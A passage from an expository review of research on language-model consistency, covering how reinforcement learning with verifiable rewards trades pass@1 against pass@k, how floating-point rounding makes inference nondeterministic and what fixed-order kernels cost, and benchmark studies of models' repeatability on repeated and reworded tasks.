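Later experiments found the same crossover, though often a small one. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, calculates from Zhou's results that GRPO's advantage over the base model on Omni-MATH shrank from 14.9 points at one attempt to 3.0 at 64, and that the base model led by 0.8 points at 256. On MATH500, the base model had still not overtaken GRPO at 256 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of a newer model, Qwen3-14B, by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to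 0.633, a drop that would equal one problem on a 30-problem test.

### Trading entropy for reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a simple relation between a model's test score R and its entropy H:

R = −a·e^H + b

H is the average entropy of the model's choice of next token, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The term e^H is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For example, if a were 0.1 and b were 0.6, a model that typically chooses between two equally likely tokens would score 0.6 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.4. As training makes the model more certain, e^H falls towards 1 and the score rises towards 0.5. The maximum score is b − a because entropy cannot fall below zero.

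The formula fitted training runs of 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in score occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and used it to predict the score 200 steps later. The predictions were typically off by 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

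On a single attempt, the model becomes more certain and more accurate together, so consistency does not come at the expense of performance. But the model also stops trying alternatives, which leaves later training with little to reward. It can also become overconfident. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated.

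Cui and colleagues traced the loss of entropy to updates that reward tokens the model already considers probable. A tiny share of tokens had an extremely large effect, so they limited the updates on those tokens. When entropy levelled off under standard GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under one version of this method. That version raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Adding a reward for entropy did not beat standard GRPO.

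These gains came from the same base models and training data, so reinforcement learning could improve the models beyond the plateau of standard GRPO. Cui and colleagues doubted that their formula was universal, because other researchers had seen different patterns with other models or with training data that the model had not generated.

### Training for longer, or with more attempts

ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, tried much longer training. Its developers argued that the pessimistic results came from subjects the base models already knew well, and that long training could expand a model's abilities in other subjects. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which ProRL's first author co-wrote, then checked the ProRL models question by question, allowing 1,024 to 16,384 attempts on each.

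The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Sampling luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the difference is probably real. Two 14-billion-parameter models from other projects each lost about 1% of the questions their starting models could solve, compared with 7% for ProRL. Those models differed from ProRL in training as well as size, so size may not explain the smaller losses.

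Results vary widely between tasks, which the totals don't show. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the success rate on one attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both the base model and the trained model solved every problem. On a puzzle about counting legs, the first ProRL model scored 28% on one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzles, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown.

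Wu and colleagues also found that some trained models had higher entropy over tokens but lower entropy over final answers. These models' wording varied more, but the models reached the same answer more often. Token entropy, which Cui and colleagues used, can therefore be a poor guide to how consistent a model's answers are.

The ProRL model stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16, and the model's mathematics scores rose again. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is 85% with 16 attempts and 0.6% with 512. The paper proves that, in a simplified single update, the sampled attempts always add to the total probability of correct answers. Correct answers outside the sample can lose probability, but this effect shrinks as the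 sample grows. In the paper's simulation, some correct tokens became less probable with small samples, but all of them became more probable with very large samples.

### Rewarding rare successes

Developers can also change the reward used in training. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses pass@k itself as the reward, so a group of attempts counts as a success if any of them is correct. This shifts training towards hard problems. Raising the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 1% to 2% adds 7 percentage points to its pass@8, but going from 60% to 61% adds only about 0.01. The method made outputs more diverse, which in turn helped the model exploit solutions that worked.

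Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the drop in pass@k to training too long on problems the model can already solve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth round and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth round would have kept almost all of the gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

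The paper's own method ignores problems that the model already solves often and gives the most weight to those it failed in all eight attempts. On those problems, the method can only make the wrong solutions less probable, which makes other solutions more probable. The table compares the base model with the model trained this way.

| Test | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% → 75.6% | 96.2% → 96.6% |
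| OlympiadBench | 28.5% → 37.1% | 78.5% → 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% → 37.1% | 80.9% → 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% |

So this model improved a lot on single attempts without losing anything over 256 attempts. The pass@256 gain on AIME amounts to only three problems, and pass@256 barely changed on the other tests. On every test, another training method reached a pass@1 between 0.9 and 2.5 points higher. A developer who cares only about single attempts would still choose one of those methods, so some trade-off remains between the methods Chen and colleagues compared.

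Zhou reduced the loss with a different method, which makes eight attempts at each problem with the base model and trains normally on any problem the base model solves at least once. On the others, it penalises the trained model for moving away from the base model. Over three training seeds, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO was therefore below the frontier in that experiment, and part of its loss brought no benefit.

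Larger gains in pass@k have come from outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly looked for problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems before continuing with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied reasoning that the model had not found by itself, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone could do the same.

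### Whether training adds anything new

If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more frequent, a trained model could never solve a problem that was truly beyond its base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some evidence that fits this. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, at temperature zero, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. However, these problems were fairly easy, and the untrained model already solved them 23.5% of the time.

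Chen and colleagues saw some problems go from no successes in 256 attempts to at least one during ordinary training. More problems went from at least one success to none, so the gains did not show in the total. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a partly trained model. The paper's explanation, still a hypothesis, is that narrowing occurs when a model has already seen worked solutions to the same questions and so has less to discover.

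Reinforcement learning may do more to expand the range of problems a model can solve when the model uses tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a model questions that took two searches, where the second depended on the result of the first. To find a film director's nationality, for example, the model must first find the director's name. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. On mathematics without tools, which was not part of the training, both solved 84. The search result is weak evidence, because the trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. *KARL* (2026) gives further support, as its search agents improved at every number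 of attempts after each round of training.

### Is the ceiling a law?

Liu comes closest to proving that the loss is unavoidable. The proof treats a model as a fixed set of strategies and training as a change in how often it uses each one. Suppose algebra solves seven problems in ten, geometry solves the other three, and the model uses each method half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@64 is nearly 100%. If training makes it use algebra 99.9% of the time, pass@1 rises to 70% but pass@64 falls to 72%.

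Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. The base model is certain to overtake the sharpened model at some number of attempts only if the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. The theorem therefore establishes the claim in the paper's subtitle, that every gain has a price, only under such conditions.

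The trade-off can disappear if one strategy is good at everything. In a counterexample based on Liu's figures, a language model divides its attempts between two specialised strategies and solves three problems with probabilities of 96%, 94% and 50%. Switching entirely to a third, more general strategy raises the second probability to 96% and the third to 100% without lowering the first. Liu's model also assumes that training can't teach a language model a better method, and whether it can is a large part of what the experiments are meant to test.

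Within this model, Liu derives a family of curves that replace e^H with e^(H/κ), where κ depends on how many strategies are almost as good as the best one. The formula of Cui and colleagues holds only when κ is 1.

I think the ceiling comes from particular training recipes. Standard GRPO with few attempts per problem reliably reaches a plateau, and training past it often reduces coverage while adding very little accuracy. But changing which tokens or problems receive updates has raised the plateau or avoided most of the loss of coverage, and no proof rules out doing both. Choosing between the best known methods still involves a trade-off, but a smaller one. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the size of this trade-off in the largest current models is uncertain.

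### Variety in open-ended writing

Pass@k can only be measured on tasks with a correct answer, but people also want variety in tasks without one. A novelist who asks for ten metaphors gains little from ten versions of the same one, and if many writers use the same model, their work may become more alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) presents evidence that language models give very similar responses to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters.

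Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this example and found that several methods of grouping the responses contradicted the two clusters. They also objected to the original baseline, which compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Two original metaphors about time will still resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter baseline, and they left open whether the wider claim is true. The original study had concluded that the remedy must come from training, but they showed that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so at least some of the missing variety was still in the models.

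## The running cost of exactly repeatable output

Even at temperature zero, rounding can make a language model give different answers to the same question. Engineers can remove this effect without retraining the model, but doing so usually makes it run more slowly.

### How the order of additions changes a word

BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, has no number between 1 and 1.0078125, so the order of addition can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

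The order in which a processor adds numbers depends on how it divides the work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with two units that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request, one unit adds a and b while the other adds c and d, and the processor then adds the two results. With four requests, each unit takes two of them and adds all four numbers in sequence for each. Both methods keep the units busy, but rounding can make their results differ.

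When identical requests produce different output, the cause is usually a change in batch size. A common explanation is that the processor's units finish at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception in which one default component on Nvidia's H100 processor gave varying results even for a single request with nothing else running. At the 280th step, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to reverse the order of two candidate tokens.

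Servers also save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the same text appears again, which can change the order of additions. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) ran 80 multi-step tasks one request at a time, with and without this reuse. Reuse changed what the model did in 36.2% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 75.0% with 4-bit weights. Without it, all 800 repeat runs matched exactly.

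In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two words had probabilities close enough for rounding to swap their ranking. "Know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined how answers diverge after such a swap. They generated 512-token answers, first one at a time and then alongside other requests. Hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference, but the tokens right after it usually differed too.

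### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

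The engineers then replaced the programs that do the additions, known as kernels, with versions that add in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical.

They measured the slowdown on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. Producing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the fixed order. Improving one kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, and they attributed much of the remaining slowdown to software that nobody had yet optimised. The running time was still about 62% longer than normal, so throughput, the number of requests completed per second, fell by about 38%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mistakenly gives the 62% figure as the loss of throughput.

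### Number formats and benchmark scores

Rounding can also change a model's test score. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero, using every combination of two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for two of the models.

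| Model and mathematics test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer steps than BF16. The largest figure, 9.15 points, amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME has only 30. The DeepSeek model also writes long chains of reasoning, which give rounding more chances to change a word. On MATH500, more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, yet its score varied by only about one point. A single run on a small test can still make one model look better than another by chance. Averaging 64 randomly sampled answers per AIME problem brought the standard deviation below one point for all four models, but it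 required generating many more answers.

Using FP32 throughout reduced the share of differing MATH500 answers to 2.2%, but doubled memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

Calculating with more digits makes harmful rounding rarer but doesn't keep the additions in the same order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that does both, with less overhead than LayerCast. In its tests, the model's main matrix calculations matched exactly across three generations of hardware.

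### Making repeatability cheaper

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer modes that do arithmetic in a fixed order. These modes slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs an exactly repeatable answer. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang normally generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the rate fell to 415.

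LLM-42 generates tokens in the usual fast way, then checks them in groups of fixed size, which fixes the order of the arithmetic. If a token doesn't match, the system replaces it and regenerates everything after it. Checking adds little overhead because the model can process existing tokens in parallel. *MarginGate* (2026) saves more work by checking only the steps where the leading candidates have close scores. Some models then needed far fewer checks, though two still needed frequent ones.

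Other systems fix the batch size. CoRun processes each prompt separately and then generates text in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. This works well on a busy server but wastes most of the computation on a quiet one. BlockLock also fixes the batch size and pads prompts to standard lengths, so the contents and lengths of other requests no longer affect the result.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels already use a fixed order, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels as its load changes. Detent tests which settings are fastest for the expected traffic, then fixes the choice of kernels in advance.

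The table compares each method's running time with that of normal operation. Some ratios are calculated from the papers' speed figures, and the tests used different models and hardware, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | What the test measured | Running time (normal = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, improved version | 1,000 short answers | 1.6 |
| SGLang's fixed-order mode, tested by Gond and colleagues | Large sets of stored requests | 1.3 to 1.6 |
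| LLM-42 | 11 requests, one of them repeatable | 1.02 |
| CoRun | One generation step for 32 requests | 1.7 |
| BlockLock | Eight benchmarks, compared with ordinary PyTorch batching | 1.005 to 1.008 |
| Detent | Time per token on several kinds of traffic | 1.04 to 1.17 |

In the CoRun test, vLLM's fixed-order mode took 4.6 times as long as normal operation. In the Detent tests, the built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The most extreme results came from overloaded servers with growing queues. When Xin and colleagues repeated two such tests at loads each system could handle, the built-in modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

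Detent's low overhead depends on predicting the traffic correctly. With settings chosen for a different kind of traffic, one test took 4.17 times as long as with the right ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports very little overhead from fixed-order kernels, which the model uses in both training and ordinary operation.

A mode described as deterministic may still produce varying scores on some models. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that models gave to every possible next token. On Gemma3-4B, all four configurations of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes produced some mismatches, both when the batch changed and when the server divided the prompt differently. These mismatches don't necessarily change any words in the output.

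Vosti's output matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a computer-checked proof covers its scheduling and memory. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's fixed-order mode, but more slowly than SGLang's fixed-order mode.

### The answers are about as good

Fixing the order makes a model slower but doesn't make its typical answer worse. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. In normal operation, the load changed the wording of 790 answers and the final result of 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because the changes mostly cancelled out. Accuracy was 93.6% with SGLang's fixed-order mode and 93.5% or 94.2% with Detent, depending on the settings. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

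Making output exactly repeatable leaves the model's weights unchanged, and rounding only decides between answers that the model scores almost equally. An operator with enough hardware can therefore have exact repetition without giving up accuracy, whereas adversarial training makes the network itself less accurate on ordinary images. With a fixed budget, the slowdown could still reduce performance indirectly, for example by leaving time for fewer attempts at a hard problem.

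### Who needs exact repetition

Someone who asks a chatbot one question gains little from exactly repeatable output. Gond and colleagues say that safety audits, model evaluations and regression tests (checks that a software change hasn't broken anything) do need it.

Audits are strictest when the auditor doesn't trust the operator. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers rival countries that have agreed to limit AI development and want to check each other's computers. If auditors accept approximate matches, an operator can hide messages in the small differences or run extra computations unnoticed. If they require exact matches, any discrepancy shows that something in the operator's report was wrong.

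Auditors only need to be able to recreate the original conditions, so answers can vary with load. Cankaya found that unmodified software gave identical results when the processor model, software versions, number format, division of work between processors and batch size were the same, except for some models with weights stored as small integers. Most of these conditions rarely change, so the operator mainly has to record the batch size at each step, which takes almost no time. If the server reuses saved work, the auditor may need to recreate that too. Patodiya reproduced all 40 test items exactly by restoring the saved state, although 14 still differed from the results without reuse.

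When engineers train a model on its own outputs through reinforcement learning, one program usually generates answers quickly and another calculates the updates. The two programs need to give each token the same probability. If they round differently, the probabilities differ and the updates don't quite fit the model that produced the answers. When Xin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with standard software, the two programs agreed exactly on only 1% to 48% of tokens.

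This mismatch can ruin training. In a test of a smaller model, using a recipe already known to fail in BF16, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps, and accuracy on AIME fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the two programs agreed exactly and the reward rose to 0.843, but each token took 18% longer. Exact repetition made the trained model better in this case, but it isn't the only remedy. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse in another experiment and prevented it either with exact agreement or by correcting the updates for the mismatch.

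### The same input, but not a similar one

Like the program that always answers "B", an exactly repeatable model can still be wrong, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out. Exact repetition can also hide uncertainty. If two words are almost tied, a fixed order selects the same one every time, so 1,000 identical answers don't show how close the other word came to being selected.

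Exact repetition also doesn't make a model stable when the input changes slightly. Detent's settings for a quiet server and for a busy one each gave repeatable results, but could produce different text for the same question because they added numbers in a different order. Rewording the question changes the calculation far more, because the model starts from different numbers. A customer service model could give one answer to "cancel my subscription" and another to "end my plan", and reproduce both exactly every time.

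## Tests of current models on repeated and reworded tasks

Several research teams have tested recent models on repeated or reworded tasks to find out whether more capable models are more consistent. The answer depends on how capable the models already are and on whether a model that fails every time counts as consistent.

### Two years of small gains

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent, using tools and taking several steps to finish a task. The team used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. They also used 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers, and left out the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them.

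They ran every task five times and calculated twelve measures:

- four of consistency between identical runs (outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, and use of time and money)
- three of robustness (to tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions)
- three of how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success
- two of safety (how often an agent broke rules, and how serious the consequences were)

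The overall reliability score leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare disasters.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, but agents still often failed on some runs of tasks they could solve. They usually chose the same kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order. The tests used a temperature of zero where possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

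Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones between identical runs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more.

The way outcomes are scored may explain part of this. A task with success rate p gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)², as described earlier. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. New models that sometimes succeed at tasks earlier models almost always failed can therefore be more accurate but less consistent.

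The team's measure for reworded instructions has a different weakness. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so a model looks perfectly robust even if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed.

Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the summary page of an online leaderboard for the same tests, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. It also notes that an agent can be reliable at open-ended reasoning but struggle with structured customer service, or the reverse. Two tests from November 2026 measure the gap between pass@k and pass^k in newer models.

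### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). For example, they asked the models to count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them, or to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

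*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the prompts form families of four, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires correct answers across repeated attempts and across the variations. Repeating one answer wouldn't be enough, because changing the objects can change the right answer.

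The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. The best score was 92.4%, so the leading model failed about one family in 13. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists the top three as GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gives four correct answers in a row only 88.5% of the time.

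Kelly and colleagues define the Family Reliability Gap as family pass@4, which requires only one success, minus family pass^4. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, every model scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4. The gap is therefore almost equal to the failure rate on family pass^4, so the models with the highest family pass^4 scores have the smallest gaps almost by definition.

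Each original question was included only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so models probably fail less often on easy questions in general than on these. The selection may also bias the results against those five models and closely related ones. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

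### Everyday tasks, three attempts each

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for four people from a folder of conflicting emails, saved web pages and messages. It tested 12 models on 100 tasks in up to five harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and takes actions. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs across all harnesses.

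On average, a single attempt succeeded 44.4% of the time. At least one of three attempts succeeded in 61.2% of cases, and all three did in 28.2%. So in a third of cases, the same model with the same settings both passed and failed the same task.

The table shows eight of the models. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of a model's successes that came from tasks it passed on all three attempts.

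| Model | Single attempt | All three attempts | Successes on tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

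By this measure, more capable models are more consistent. If GPT-6 Astra passes a task on one attempt, there is about a 78% chance that it also passes on the other two. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chance is about 36%.

The comparison changes if failing every time also counts as consistent, because the weakest and strongest models were then both more consistent than one in the middle. A task with mixed results contributes either one or two passes, which limits how many such tasks a model can have. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, had mixed results on at most about 31% of tasks, while Muse Wonder Full, the model in the middle, had them on at least about 32%. For GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, the figure was 26%.

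Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full passed almost the same share of single attempts, but Opus passed all three attempts 3.4 percentage points more often. The test had only 100 tasks, so a difference this small could be luck.

The harness, the software around a model, also affects its pass rate and apparent consistency. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra passed 64.7% of single attempts and passed all three attempts in 54.7% of cases. In Claude Code, the figures were 55.4% and 37.7%.

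Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the grading. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for the task. In 531 attempts at the restaurant task, agents chose the right place 522 times but passed only 152 times, mostly because they didn't name all the files that supported their choice. An AI judge grades 90 of the 100 tasks. Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. A model could therefore seem inconsistent even if it produced identical work three times.

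### The same question in other words

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, and gave every version to 13 models. They turned off random sampling so that it wouldn't cause differences between answers.

Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but results on individual questions changed much more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters got 16.9% of the original questions right. Its accuracy was also 16.9% when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result across all wordings, but the two sets of results differed on 23.1% of the questions. Some of these differences were probably between a wrong answer and no answer, since the grading treats these as different.

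The table compares six sizes of Qwen 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. "Conflicts" is the share of questions on which a model's results differed between at least two wordings.

| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K conflicts | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 31.7% | 1.1% | 47.2% |
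| 4 billion | 90.8% | 23.1% | 1.7% | 43.1% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 20.8% | 3.0% | 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 17.2% | 5.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% | 35.5% |

On the mathematics problems, larger models were generally more accurate and always more consistent. On SimpleQA, the smallest model was by far the most consistent but got nothing right. Llama-3.1-8B had even fewer conflicts, at 4.2%, because it declined to answer nearly all the questions. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model on this test, at 38.3%, and had conflicts on 29.7% of questions.

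Averaged over all four tests, larger Qwen 3 models were more accurate and less affected by wording. Letting a model reason at length before answering also improved both accuracy and consistency. This is better evidence than the comparison between sizes because it tests the same model with and without long reasoning. But long reasoning takes more computation, and many answers still depended on the wording. A few of the conflicting answers may reflect real changes in meaning, since human annotators who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that 92% to 98% asked the same thing.

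Faghih and colleagues also had seven models reword each SimpleQA question themselves before answering it. Six gave more correct answers, but they also gave more wrong answers and left fewer questions unanswered. For Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and wrong answers from 48.3% to 76.3%.

In an earlier experiment, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five rewordings of each question in six multiple-choice tests. On average, models gave the same answer to all versions of a question about 70% to 85% of the time. More accurate models tended to be less consistent among those with up to 15 billion parameters (correlation −0.51), but more consistent among larger models (correlation 0.79).

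Six of the small models help to explain the negative correlation. Their scores were almost identical on every test, and all close to 25%. For example, BLOOM-560M and Falcon-7B, which come from different developers, both scored 22% on one science test, 27% on another, 25% on HellaSwag and 23% on MMLU. We would expect these scores if each model always chose the same option, like the program that always answers "B". Such models are almost perfectly consistent but almost useless, so including them makes higher consistency appear to go with lower accuracy.

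Lunardi and colleagues also had models reason step by step, taking the most common answer from five attempts. Consistency across wordings fell by about 7%, and accuracy typically rose by less than 3% even among models that could reason this way reliably. This conflicts with the result for Qwen 3, possibly because many of the older models produced faulty reasoning steps.

### Agents that repeat their mistakes

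*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared tasks rather than whole models. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, searching for and reading articles to do so. Each question required combining facts from several articles. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions each model used on each question.

Depending on the model, answers were right 82% to 87% of the time when the model used at most two sequences, but only 41% to 65% of the time when it used four or more. The comparison between models was less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent, but Gemini 3 Pro was much more consistent than Llama 3.1 70B and slightly less accurate.

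Difficulty explains much of the link between consistency and accuracy. Mehta sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by the four models' average success. On easy questions, Gemini was 16.5 points more accurate when it was consistent, but Claude was no more accurate, getting more than 90% right either way. After a statistical adjustment for difficulty, the link remained for three of the four models but was weak for two of those. The adjustment may remove too much of the link, because the measure of difficulty includes each model's own results.

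When models behaved consistently on hard questions, their answers were often wrong. Automatic grading marked 52 of 61 such cases wrong, though about 30% of those 52 were grading errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" when the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul". The other 70% were real mistakes that a model made in much the same way each time. With a more forgiving grading rule, consistent runs were again more accurate than inconsistent ones, even on hard questions.

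Repeating the task doesn't correct such mistakes. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama, so disagreement between runs would reveal a smaller share of Claude's errors.

### Why these correlations don't show a price

Task difficulty can make consistency and accuracy rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 5% on hard ones. Two attempts get the same grade 90.5% of the time on an easy or a hard task, but only 50% of the time on a medium one. The same model's consistent results will therefore usually be correct on a test of mostly easy and medium tasks, but usually wrong on a test of mostly medium and hard tasks.

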